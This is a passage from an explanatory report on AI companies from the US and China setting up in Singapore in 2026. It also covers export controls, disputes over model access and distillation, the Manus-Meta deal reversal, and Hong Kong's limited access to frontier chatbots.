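The clearest case is Aaru, whose first base outside New York is in Singapore. It expects the office to serve customers from Southeast Asia to Japan and South Korea. Ned Koh, who co-founded the company in 2024 at 19, told Leow that Singapore had "phenomenal" access to infrastructure, talent and partnerships. The office should also help Aaru work with the consulting firms EY and Accenture (Accenture is also an investor). Koh hopes to win consumer goods groups in the Philippines, Indonesia and Malaysia but did not name any. The company was hiring for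 commercial rather than engineering jobs and would not disclose a headcount target.

Exa, which makes a search engine for AI systems, also fits Bloomberg's claim, as it calls its Singapore office its first in Asia. Unlike Cursor and Aaru, it plans to do core engineering there, on the software that finds and retrieves web pages. It wants to recruit from the city's two best-known universities.

### Harvey, Cognition and Sierra

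Harvey announced its Singapore office in March 2026 and opened it on 2 June. Its first Asia-Pacific office opened in Sydney in September 2025 (Doraisamy, 2025), followed by one in Bengaluru. Singapore was therefore not Harvey's first Asian office, even if Sydney is not counted as part of Asia.

Harvey had several customers in Singapore before it opened an office there. Its first customer in Southeast Asia was the law firm WongPartnership. Rajah & Tann, another large firm, uses the software to search its pre-drafted documents with everyday-language queries. The courts are also customers, and in 2025 they introduced a tool that summarises cases for people who represent themselves in the Small Claims Tribunals. *Legal AI start-up Harvey opens Singapore office* (Lee, 2026) reported these details, along with plans to hire more than 32 people in sales, operations and legal engineering. When the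 office opened, Harvey (2026) listed two customers that were not in its March announcement, Sreenivasan Chambers and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which advises and represents the government.

Harvey opened the office mainly to support these customers. It also cited Singapore's position as Asia's leading centre for international arbitration, with English-language courts and a common law system. Few other AI companies would care about that, but Harvey's customers are lawyers, and if its tool works for a Singapore firm's cross-border deals, the firm's other offices may adopt it too.

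Cognition also doesn't qualify, though only narrowly, because it launched in Japan just before announcing its Singapore headquarters on 29 April 2026. CRN Asia's *Cognition establishes Japan entity in first expansion into Asia* describes the Japan launch as the company's first move into the region. The title of Cognition's *Devin heads east* (2026) uses the word "opens" for the Singapore headquarters, but according to TechNode Global, the physical office in the business district was due to open later in the year.

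Cognition had staff in Singapore from the beginning because it bought Havana, a local startup that builds AI agents, and kept its team. It plans to add engineers, salespeople and others over two years but has not said how many. It chose Singapore because of demand from large companies, skilled local developers and the government's commitment to AI.

The bank OCBC already used Cognition's software. Cognition says the bank's code passed system integration tests on the first attempt more than 80 per cent of the time, up from less than 50 per cent. These tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and each failure delays a release, so this would be a large improvement for a bank. But Cognition did not explain how OCBC made the comparison or what else the bank had changed.

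The order in which Sierra opened its offices is harder to establish. Sierra makes AI agents that answer customers' questions for other businesses. Its *Singapore, here we come* announces a regional headquarters for Southeast Asia but is undated. The announcement describes a late-night conversation with Anthony Tan, the chief executive of Grab, that persuaded the founders to concentrate on customer support, then resumes "two years later". Sierra started in 2023, so the announcement probably dates from 2025.

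Singapore was quite likely Sierra's first Asian office, but if so, it probably opened too early to count as a 2026 arrival. Sierra announced its Tokyo office on 4 December 2025, according to Axios' *Sierra secures Softbank investment and Japan expansion* (2025). Sierra's *No worries vs please hold*, which introduces the Sydney office, lists Singapore before Tokyo, though the list may not be chronological.

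| Company | Date in Singapore | Earlier Asian offices | Planned staff and work | Customers named in Singapore | Main stated reason | First in Asia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Opened early May 2026 | None known | 200 across Asia-Pacific, Singapore share unknown; sales and deployment | Unknown | Demand across the region | Almost certainly |
| Aaru | Registered mid-September 2026 | None | Number unknown; commercial jobs | Unknown | Infrastructure, talent and partners | Yes |
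| Exa | Unknown | None | Number unknown; core engineering | Unknown | Engineers from local universities | Yes |
| Harvey | Opened 2 June 2026 | Bengaluru, after Sydney | More than 32; sales, operations and legal engineering | WongPartnership, the courts and others | Existing customers | No |
| Cognition | Announced 29 April 2026 | Tokyo | Number unknown; engineering, sales and partnerships | OCBC | Business demand and developers | No, by weeks |
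| Sierra | Unknown, probably 2025 | Unknown whether Tokyo came first | Number unknown; regional headquarters with some engineers | Unknown | Customers in Southeast Asia | Unknown |

Suppose Bloomberg counted 20 American companies, including Cursor, Aaru, Exa, Harvey, Cognition, Anthropic and Databricks. Three of those seven opened their first Asian office in Singapore. For a majority of the 20 to have done so, at least eight of the other 13 must have too. That is plausible, because well-known companies, which are the easiest to check, are also the most likely to have already opened elsewhere in Asia.

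Some of the small companies are also hard to classify. Cequence Security, a Californian firm that protects apps from automated attacks, opened a Singapore headquarters on 1 November 2026. It plans to hire three to five people over 18 months, starting with sales (Lim, 2026, *US-based Cequence Security opens Singapore office as it eyes Asia-Pacific growth*). They will also oversee the company's other teams in the region, so Singapore isn't its first office there if any of those teams already has one.

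### Plaud, an office that does engineering

Plaud has moved more technical work to Singapore than most of these companies have. It sells a credit-card-sized recorder that sticks to the back of a phone. An app transcribes and summarizes the recordings.

Plaud opened a regional headquarters in Singapore on 16 September 2026, two years after its first hire there. Xu, the chief executive, said at the opening that the company had begun with "a very modest idea" of building a data engineering team. It then grew from 10 people to about 100 in roughly nine months, Ang reported. Plaud already had about 100 people in June, so if the September figure was up to date, it had hardly grown since June and needed about 50 more people in three and a half months to reach its target of 150.

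Plaud's jobs in Singapore are unusually varied. Teams there design its subscription plans and user interface, and run its data systems, which store and process Asia-Pacific customers' recordings in the city. In June it was hiring AI engineers, data scientists and specialists in AI agents, according to *AI start-up Plaud invests $10m in Singapore* (Lee, 2026). Plaud wants its agents to act on what people say in a meeting, for example by booking a room for the next one. It also plans to make Singapore a base for finance, human resources and global legal compliance. With 150 people, the Singapore office would have about a quarter of Plaud's worldwide staff.

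Languages are one reason to do this work in Singapore. Xu said Asia is among the hardest places to build AI that understands context, because people switch between languages and dialects as they talk. A transcription program built for one language at a time will make mistakes when a Singaporean starts a sentence in English and finishes it in Mandarin. Engineers there can notice these mistakes in their own meetings, but they would still need recordings and testers from elsewhere for Thai, Korean or Vietnamese.

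Plaud, however, is a poor example of a first Asian office. It also has offices in Shenzhen, Beijing and Tokyo, and one of its founders was running a factory in Shenzhen when the company began. Tech Edition's *Plaud makes Singapore its first APAC research hub in S$10 million expansion* probably uses a definition of Asia-Pacific that excludes China, since Plaud's 12 Asia-Pacific markets exclude mainland China and Japan. The other possibility is that Plaud does no research in its Chinese offices.

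Plaud announced in June that it would invest at least S$10 million in Singapore, and in September it raised the total to at least S$20 million. Cher (2026), in *AI firm Plaud doubles investment in Singapore to S$20 million*, and Lianhe Zaobao's *AI笔记公司Plaud在新加坡设区域总部 投资额翻倍至2000万元* (2026) both describe the new amount as double the original. The June money was for office space, hiring and other costs of expansion, according to TechNode Global (2026). Plaud did not say over what period it would spend either sum.

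Plaud's S$20 million pledge would cover its new headquarters for a little over a year, unless it includes only the cost of the new hires. The office, in the Marina Bay Financial Centre, has 15,000 square feet. At S$12 per square foot a month, the rent would be about S$2.2 million a year. If 150 employees cost an average of S$100,000 each, salaries would add S$15 million a year. Plaud can afford more than it pledged, since it expects about US$100 million of revenue from Asia-Pacific in 2026.

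### Why a company that sells online needs an office

A programmer in Jakarta can subscribe to a coding tool with a credit card in a few minutes without speaking to anyone, but a bank may need months of meetings to buy one. Its purchasing department checks whether the supplier is financially sound. Its security staff ask where the bank's code will go, who can read it and how quickly the supplier would report a breach. Lawyers then negotiate who pays if something goes wrong. A salesperson who knows the bank's managers can shorten this process considerably.

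Cursor chose a manager, Green, who had spent more than a decade at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. A Cursor executive told Tarre that Green brings the "level of trust" needed to get the technology into large enterprises. Security staff who are nervous about letting an AI tool read their code may well prefer to hear about it from someone who has sold them security products before.

After a sale, Harvey's legal engineers and customer success staff help the law firm set up the software and get its lawyers to use it. If the lawyers don't use it, the firm may not renew its subscription.

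Time zones make it harder to do all this from California. Singapore is 15 or 16 hours ahead of San Francisco, so a question a bank sends at three in the afternoon arrives around midnight. The time difference between Singapore and Tokyo, Seoul, Sydney or Bengaluru is no more than about three hours, so one team can answer customers in all of them during the working day. Russell Kaplan, Cognition's president, told Gordon (2026), in *‘Devin-kun’*, that the company can also use its computing capacity more evenly because people in Japan are at work while people in New York are asleep. That is a good reason to find customers in Asia, but it applies wherever the office is.

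A Singapore subsidiary can sign contracts under local law, employ people directly and apply for work passes for foreign staff. Relativity (2026), which sells software for searching legal documents, announced in April that it would set up a Singapore company so that it could hire there. It already had customers in Asia-Pacific.

Language matters most for products that the public talks to. Sierra advertised a job in Singapore for a Thai-speaking engineer (*Software Engineer, Agent (Thai Speaking)*, 2026), although it says its agents work in more than 30 languages. A model may write correct Thai and still sound rude to a customer, and an engineer who doesn't speak Thai won't notice. Singapore is a convenient place to gather engineers from several countries who speak their customers' languages, though Bangkok has more Thai speakers.

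None of these reasons makes an office essential. Cequence earned about a third of its revenue in Asia-Pacific, from customers such as NTT Docomo and Philippine Airlines, before it had a Singapore headquarters. Harvey won Singapore's courts and several of the country's leading law firms as customers while working from abroad. Both companies opened their offices after winning these customers, mainly to keep them and find more.

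A young company first needs a few people in the right time zone, and they don't necessarily need a building. Cursor advertised its senior technical job as remote work from Singapore. An office there is therefore cheap to open and about as cheap to close. None of these companies gave tax incentives, which are worth little to a startup without profits, as a reason for choosing Singapore.

### Why others began in Tokyo or Sydney

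Tokyo is Singapore's strongest competitor for a first office. Fortune noted that OpenAI opened there in 2024, before coming to Singapore. Anthropic and Cognition also started their Asian expansion in Tokyo. Gordon says American AI companies prefer to enter Asia through Japan.

Japan's main attraction is the size of its market. It has about 20 times as many people as Singapore, and many of its companies and public offices run on old software that few people know how to maintain. The government estimated in 2023 that the country would be short of 789,000 software engineers by 2030. The shortage suits Cognition particularly well because its agent, Devin, does some of an engineer's work. Kaplan told Gordon that the city government of Sapporo had to modernise more than a million lines of code. He estimated the job at 200 months of one engineer's time and said that, with Devin, it took about a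 quarter of that. The estimate comes from the seller, but AI agents are good at rewriting old code.

Japan was Cognition's first or second most active country before the company had an office there. Users there had debated which honorific to attach to Devin's name and settled on the friendly "Devin-kun".

Serving Japan from Singapore is difficult because large Japanese companies usually want to do business in Japanese, often through a local partner. Cognition hired a president for Japan with more than 30 years in the country's software industry and works with a Tokyo consultancy, ULS Consulting, which helped bring Devin to Mizuho Securities. Investment can also influence where a startup opens an office. Sierra's *Aspiring to omotenashi* announced the company's Tokyo office together with an investment from a SoftBank fund, and described Japan as one of the world's biggest markets for business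 software.

Sydney appeals to companies that sell to lawyers. Harvey called Australia a "core market" and immediately hired for 15 jobs there. Legora, its Swedish competitor, also had a Sydney office before it opened in Singapore and Tokyo in May 2026 (Doraisamy, 2026, *Legora opens offices in Singapore, Tokyo*). Australia's legal market is much larger than Singapore's. Australia also uses English and common law, so a product built for London or New York needs less adaptation there than in Tokyo. Anthropic gave a more general reason for choosing Sydney, citing strong demand from businesses in Australia and New Zealand.

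None of the companies examined here entered the region through Bengaluru or Seoul, though Anthropic opened in both before Singapore and Harvey opened in Bengaluru. Both companies presumably chose Bengaluru for its huge supply of engineers and India's large market. Singapore can't compete on the number or cost of engineers, and it also faces competition from nearby Kuala Lumpur. Kaplan described the engineers his team met in Kuala Lumpur as among the world's best at managing AI agents, and Cognition has started a training programme for engineers in Malaysia.

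Cognition manages its South Korean business from Singapore, but Kaplan was already considering both South Korea and Australia for expansion. Singapore is a sensible first office for a company with a few customers in each of several countries. Once one of those countries brings in enough revenue, the company has good reason to hire its next salespeople there instead.

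## Chinese AI firms in Singapore and their access to American models

Bloomberg named only two Chinese companies, MiroMind and PixVerse, among the AI firms that came to Singapore in 2026. Most of the large Chinese technology companies in Singapore arrived earlier, so this low share doesn't reflect how many operate there. TikTok's creator ByteDance, the fashion retailer Shein and the games company miHoYo all use the city as an international base, according to KrASIA's *PixVerse hits unicorn valuation with new Series C funding*. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's biggest AI developers, have also had offices there for years.

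A list can also omit a company's origin, as might happen with Plaud. *PixVerse raises USD $439 million to expand into games* (Salivio, 2026) describes PixVerse only as based in Singapore.

The Chinese government has also discouraged departures. In March 2026 it warned AI founders against transferring talent abroad, according to Stefanie Kam's *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge* (2026), a paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The warning presumably kept some founders in China, though its effect on the number of offices opened abroad can't be measured.

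### MiroMind and PixVerse

MiroMind belongs to Shanda Group, the investment company of the Chinese billionaire Chen Tianqiao. It already called itself a Singapore-headquartered organisation on 18 January 2026, when it published *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* (2026). Its arrival that year was therefore partly a reorganisation. MiroMind would do only basic research in Singapore towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can), while other Shanda subsidiaries would build and sell applications in their local markets. Professor Jifeng Dai, a technical adviser, also left on 18 January.

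MiroMind asked some of its Shanghai staff to move, telling them their research would continue if they did, according to tech360.tv's *Shanda Group's MiroMind Shifts AI Research to Singapore*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report. In May it suspended its MiroThinker service in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao's MiroMind halts China services*. Kam adds that the company has distanced itself from American businesses since Beijing's warnings. Few companies could pull back from both countries, but MiroMind is a research lab with a rich owner, so it needs customers less than most.

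PixVerse came to Singapore mainly to sell its products. The company says its office there handles partnerships, market development and sales to businesses, with a focus on North America and the rest of Asia. Its chief executive, Changhu Wang, belongs to EDB's Global Founder Programme, so the government was directly involved in the move. PixVerse had 16 million monthly users when it announced the office.

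PixVerse's funding shows how mixed such a company's ownership can be. When it announced a large fundraising round, PixVerse named international investors such as Antler and iGlobe Partners and grouped the rest as "other investors". Meng's *Aishi Technology Secures $300M in China's Biggest AI Video Funding Round* names some of the rest, including two Chinese state-backed funds, Yizhuang State Investment and Su Venture Capital. Funds tied to UOB and OCBC, two of Singapore's biggest banks, also invested. Alibaba joined in July, in an extension that brought the total to US$439 million.

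### Tencent, Alibaba and the reasons for coming

Alibaba controls Lazada, a large Southeast Asian shopping site based in Singapore, and has run a research institute with Nanyang Technological University since 2018. Tencent made Singapore its Southeast Asian hub in 2020. In June 2026 Ang reported that Tencent had increased its investment there, but gave no sum or headcount.

Tencent and Alibaba both need AI researchers, and so do their competitors. Chinese technology giants were offering people with AI doctorates pay starting at US$150,000 a year (about S$192,000), 60 per cent more than the minimum a recruiter quoted for a mid-career forward-deployed engineer. The pay range covers Chinese companies in general, so it is unclear what Tencent or Alibaba pays, or how many such jobs there are.

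Travel is another reason to hire locally, because an engineer hired in Singapore can visit customers abroad without asking anyone in China. Gunja Gargeshwari, the chief revenue officer of Bright Data, told Ang that researchers at some of its Chinese customers can't leave China without telling the government, and that those companies need a Singapore office with local employees. This is a supplier's account of unnamed customers, but it fits the warning that Beijing gave founders in March.

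Chinese companies also come for computing power. They train models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that are hard to obtain in China, and serve foreign customers from the same region, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. Chinese law bars the technology giants from taking private data out of the country, so if a Shanghai bank wants a model trained on its own records, the training has to happen in China.

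A Singapore subsidiary can also buy American AI services that its parent can't use at home. In 2026 this became the most disputed reason for opening an office there, though few companies would advertise it.

### Manus and the limits of moving

Butterfly Effect, the startup behind Manus, moved its headquarters to Singapore rather than just opening an office there. It then sold itself to an American company and had to undo the sale. Its case is the best test of whether relocating changes how governments treat a Chinese company.

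Butterfly Effect started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. That June, co-founder Zhang Tao confirmed at a conference in Singapore that the company's headquarters was now in the city, Malay Mail (2025) reported. Some speculated that the company wanted to get around American chip controls. Ang gives broader motives, which are to avoid scrutiny from Western regulators and to reach foreign capital. The company laid off staff in China during the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com repost of a South China Morning Post article.

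Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for more than US$2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, ordered the parties to reverse the sale on national security grounds. It was the first time China had publicly blocked a foreign acquisition for reasons of economic security, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026).

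Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law. In Kam's reading, Chinese officials were concerned about where the early research took place, who would control the core technology after the sale, and where the engineers would take their knowledge. The law firm O'Melveny noted that the order referred to the purchase of the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. That wording let the regulators ignore where Butterfly Effect was registered. Ang quotes Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who advises on China, as saying that the regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure".

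The sources differ on how much of Manus was still in China. Ang writes that its continued presence there gave Beijing a basis for jurisdiction, while O'Melveny writes that Manus had dismantled its Chinese operations. If O'Melveny is right, the lesson for other founders is harsher, because even a nearly complete departure did not stop Beijing from asserting jurisdiction.

China had no obvious way to enforce the order in a Singapore court, but it probably didn't need to. Meta earned more than US$18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, many times the price of Manus, and a company with that much to lose is likely to obey even if it thinks the order is legally weak.

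In June, Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back from Meta for US$2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. By early September, the founders were running Manus independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

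On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than US$500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that the private equity firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round. Manus's annualised revenue had grown from US$100 million at the time of the sale to Meta to about US$500 million by June. Meta had paid about 20 times annualised revenue, while the planned buyback price was only four times the June figure. If the investors paid that price, they got a bargain, and Meta lost most of the gain from a successful purchase.

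Manus was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, the country it had left, to prepare for a Hong Kong stock market listing in 2027 or later. China's securities regulator has been tightening its rules on companies that run a mainland business through a foreign holding company, according to Withers. This may be one reason for the plan.

Moving to Singapore helped Manus find foreign customers and an American buyer, but the strategy failed when the owners tried to transfer the technology and the team to a US competitor. Beijing has not objected in the same way to Chinese-founded companies that only sell their products from Singapore, so PixVerse faces much less risk from this precedent than MiroMind would if its owner wanted to sell the company.

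### The sales to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had sold advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed the sales. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of links to the Chinese military. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) called Singapore a "side door" to American AI and stressed that the sales were legal.

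The sales were legal because American law does not treat all Chinese companies the same. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that export controls target particular companies and locations rather than the technology itself. That is roughly right for access to AI models, but chip rules are stricter, and in 2026 the US government also restricted some models by name.

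| American measure | What it attaches to | Effect on a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's Entity List | Named companies and organisations | A supplier needs a licence if the subsidiary is on the list |
| Advanced chip controls | The chip's performance, its destination and the buyer's parent | A supplier needs a licence if the ultimate parent has its headquarters in China |
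| Pentagon's 1260H list | Named companies with alleged military links | Limits business with the Defense Department but does not ban commercial sales |
| Restrictions on particular models in 2026 | Named models, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 | No access while the restriction applies, whoever owns the subsidiary |

A supplier needs an American licence to sell a rack of advanced Nvidia chips to Tencent's Singapore subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. No such rule applies for the subsidiary to send questions to an ordinary OpenAI model. The subsidiary receives the answers, while the model stays on OpenAI's servers. Singapore is not a restricted place, and the 1260H list does not prohibit selling it this access.

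The subsidiary could also rent time on someone else's chips. The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to such remote use, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval to become law. It covers access to hardware, so extending controls to the use of AI models would be a further step.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change for a year that November, during a trade truce with China. The extended rule would not have stopped these sales, because the list at issue was the Pentagon's, not the Entity List.

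### Why a lawful sale is still disputed

Critics argue that the sales defeat the purpose of the chip controls, which is to slow China's development of AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks companies based in China should not get the most advanced American models, no matter where they connect from, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. If a subsidiary in Singapore uses an American model to write better software, it can easily send that software to its parent company in Hangzhou.

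The biggest worry is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. This lets the developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to create. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba after detecting suspected distillation, and reported the matter to the US government. The suspension became public only in July, when the Financial Times asked OpenAI about its sales, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

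There is also a reasonable case for allowing the sales. Most business uses of AI, such as answering a shopper's question about a late parcel, have no military value. OpenAI can monitor a customer that buys openly and cut it off, as it did here, but a customer that hides its identity is harder to find. A subsidiary that loses access to American models can also switch to Chinese ones, which would shift revenue from American companies to the developers Washington wants to slow down.

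### The suppliers' own rules

Because the law leaves this largely open, each supplier decides which Chinese-owned customers to accept. OpenAI does not offer its models inside China. It accepts some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can apply safeguards and monitor for misuse, and does not treat a company's origin as the only factor, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google told the Financial Times that its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It acknowledged that geographical limits alone can't prevent distillation, since a skilled user can get around them.

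Anthropic is much stricter. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in China or another country where it does not offer Claude. The ban applies wherever the customer is based, and Anthropic justifies it on national security grounds, 信報財經新聞 reported. The company has also pressed Washington for broader export controls, according to Constantin.

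Anthropic's 50 per cent ownership rule can affect direct competitors in Singapore differently. Shopee can use Claude because Tencent's stake in Shopee's owner, Sea, is large but has long been a minority one. Lazada, Shopee's main competitor in Southeast Asia, can't use Claude because it belongs to Alibaba.

Anthropic's ban is hard to enforce. In June 2026 the company told the US Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have looked like ordinary heavy users. Alibaba did not comment. It has also asked an American court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious". In early July Anthropic announced new measures against Chinese companies that evade its ban.

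If the accusations against Alibaba are true, neither approach worked well. OpenAI accepted some Chinese-owned customers and still suspected distillation, while Anthropic refused them and found what it considers a much larger operation hidden behind false accounts. A company that breaks a ban at least can't claim it misunderstood the rule. For an honest Chinese-owned business in Singapore, the difference between the two suppliers' policies currently matters more than American law does.

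### Rule changes in Washington and Beijing

The July report did not lead to a quick change in American law. In mid-October Constantin still described Singapore as unrestricted, and there is no sign that the United States had imposed a general ban on model access for Chinese-owned subsidiaries by early December. The June order against Anthropic's models, which according to Ang barred non-Americans from using Mythos, was a bigger problem for Singapore because it affected the country's own banks and agencies as much as Chinese subsidiaries there.

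China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface, and it exempts technology that is already public. Licensing would be simpler for companies releasing a restricted model as open source. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

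For Chinese companies in Singapore, much would depend on where the model runs. PixVerse could keep its model on servers in China and sell videos to a Singapore advertising agency. It would need a licence to put a restricted model on servers in Singapore, perhaps because a customer's data had to stay there. The draft could cause more difficulty for a research lab such as MiroMind if sending unpublished methods from Shanghai to Singapore also counts as an export.

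The rules are a draft, and the final list may be shorter. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Beijing will therefore learn which companies are moving which technologies abroad before it starts refusing permission.

### Singapore's position

Singapore's ministers set out the government's general position on foreign export controls in early 2025, during a dispute over Nvidia chips. They said the country is not obliged to enforce controls that another country imposes alone, but does not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to evade them. That February, prosecutors charged three men with fraud rather than with breaching American export rules, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would ultimately use a set of servers.

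By that standard, the government has little reason to object to the sales that became public in July. OpenAI and Google knew who their customers were, and American law allowed the sales. The government would have much more reason to object if a Chinese company used a Singapore address and a false name to open thousands of accounts.

This approach lets Singapore avoid taking sides, but it depends on American law staying permissive. If Washington banned model sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, Singapore would have to decide how much to help identify them. Registered shareholders are easy to check, but it is harder to detect an informal agreement that gives somebody in Beijing a veto.

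### Chinese models in Singapore's own systems

Singapore also depends on Chinese AI, as Ang noted in November. AI Singapore, the national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

Qwen was a sensible base for SEA-LION because it already handled Thai, Indonesian and other languages of the region. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, a scale AI Singapore could not have paid for. AI Singapore then trained it further on roughly 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the original amount, so most of SEA-LION's abilities still come from Alibaba's work.

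OCBC uses a more varied set of models. In 2025 the bank had about 30 internal tools built on open-weight models. It used Google's Gemma to summarise documents, Qwen to help write code and DeepSeek to analyse market trends. This approach lets a bank choose the best free model for each job and replace it when a better one appears.

Qwen is an open-weight model, so a bank that runs it on its own servers keeps control of its data, and neither Alibaba nor the US government can switch the model off. Chinese models like Qwen are therefore among the least likely to become suddenly unavailable in Singapore.

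Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on political speech, and their models often avoid subjects such as Taiwan or give slanted answers about them. This hardly matters in a coding tool, but it could in a SEA-LION chatbot for schools, for example if a pupil in Manila asked who owns a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Further training can correct some of these answers, but only if someone tests the model to find them.

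Access to future versions of Qwen is less certain than access to current ones. The Chinese draft rules exempt models that are already public, but a later Qwen could need a licence, or Alibaba could stop releasing its best models. AI Singapore has reduced this risk by keeping a version of SEA-LION based on Gemma, an American model.

### Can Singapore stay neutral?

Chinese and American companies still treat Singapore as neutral ground. Gargeshwari told Ang that all the AI companies Bright Data works with from China, South Korea and Japan use the city as a hub. Anthropic, which bars Chinese-controlled customers, opened its office there three months after the July report. PixVerse has funding from Alibaba, Chinese state-backed funds and Singapore's banks, and is trying to sell to North American businesses from its Singapore office.

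Kam lists the qualities that make this possible, including predictable law, the use of English and credibility with both Asian and Western investors. These qualities took decades to build, and neither Washington nor Beijing can easily take them away. Both governments also gain from them, since American companies earn revenue in the region and Chinese companies reach customers who would hesitate to sign a contract in Shenzhen.

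Neutrality may become harder to maintain. Beijing judged Manus by its origins, and Washington's chip rules already take account of who owns a company, even when it operates in another country. If both governments apply the same approach to AI models and researchers, a Singapore registration will count for less each year. Kam also warns that firms in Singapore could unknowingly help others obtain restricted chips, cloud services or models. One serious case could persuade Washington to restrict sales to all of Singapore, which would hurt its banks and hospitals as well as the Chinese companies.

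An AI business is harder to keep neutral than a clothing or games business. Shein, which also moved its headquarters to Singapore, depends on Chinese factories that can't follow it. An AI company's value lies largely in its researchers and what they know, as Kam points out, and they can take that knowledge to a competitor in another country within weeks. Both governments therefore have a stronger reason to intervene early.

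Singapore will probably remain a base from which American and Chinese companies serve customers in other countries. It is much less likely to remain a place where a Chinese AI company can move and no longer be treated as Chinese by the American or Chinese government. Founders who only want a base for serving foreign customers can still move there with some confidence, provided their most valuable technology doesn't need to cross a border.

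Kam proposes that Southeast Asian governments screen AI investments with a common checklist covering who ultimately owns and can direct a company, where its core technology came from, and how it obtains chips and cloud services. Officials would apply it to companies from every country, so a complicated American ownership structure would get the same scrutiny as a Chinese one. The screening would slow a process that now takes a small startup a few weeks, and some Chinese founders would go elsewhere. But Singapore would learn about a hidden owner before Washington or Beijing did, and could limit the checks to companies that handle sensitive technology.

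## Why Hong Kong is losing ground in access to AI

Hong Kong and Singapore have competed for banks and office workers for decades. 信報財經新聞 reported in December that Singapore is now ahead because people there can use frontier AI models more freely. For several years, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered ChatGPT and Claude in Singapore but not in Hong Kong. Large international banks had still been using Claude in Hong Kong under their own contracts, but some of them lost access in 2026. Google opened its Gemini chatbot to everyone in the city the same year.

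### Which services are missing

Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* both list Singapore and Taiwan but not Hong Kong, Macau or mainland China. OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build its models into their software, is supported only in places on a separate list. OpenAI may block or suspend accounts used from unsupported places. Even a customer from Singapore may have trouble logging in while visiting one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

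ChatGPT has been unavailable in Hong Kong since at least 2023. The Wall Street Journal asked OpenAI and Microsoft that year why they limited access there, but neither commented, according to Marketing-Interactive. Claude's website opened to the public in July 2023 and reached 95 countries a few months later, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*, but Hong Kong was not among the places added.

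In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic attributes its regional limits to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" without saying which apply to Hong Kong. It also argues that companies under Chinese control can be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so Beijing's growing authority over Hong Kong is probably part of the reason. OpenAI has not publicly explained its choice, and Caixin Global's *Google to open Gemini to all users in Hong Kong* (2026) gives policy risk as the presumed cause.

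Google has judged the risk differently. It began selling Gemini to business users in Hong Kong in 2024, and on 16 March 2026 it announced that it would open the web version to everyone. *Google's Gemini AI chatbot is finally available in Hong Kong* (Leung, 2026) reports that the mobile app followed within days and topped the App Store charts. In July Google added Gemini Spark, an agent that can handle everyday administrative work, according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Google makes Gemini Spark AI agent available to Hongkongers*. Google is subject to the same American laws as OpenAI and Anthropic, so those laws evidently don't force a company to keep its chatbot out of Hong Kong. The decision is the supplier's, and OpenAI or Anthropic could change its mind as Google did.

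### Company contracts and cloud services

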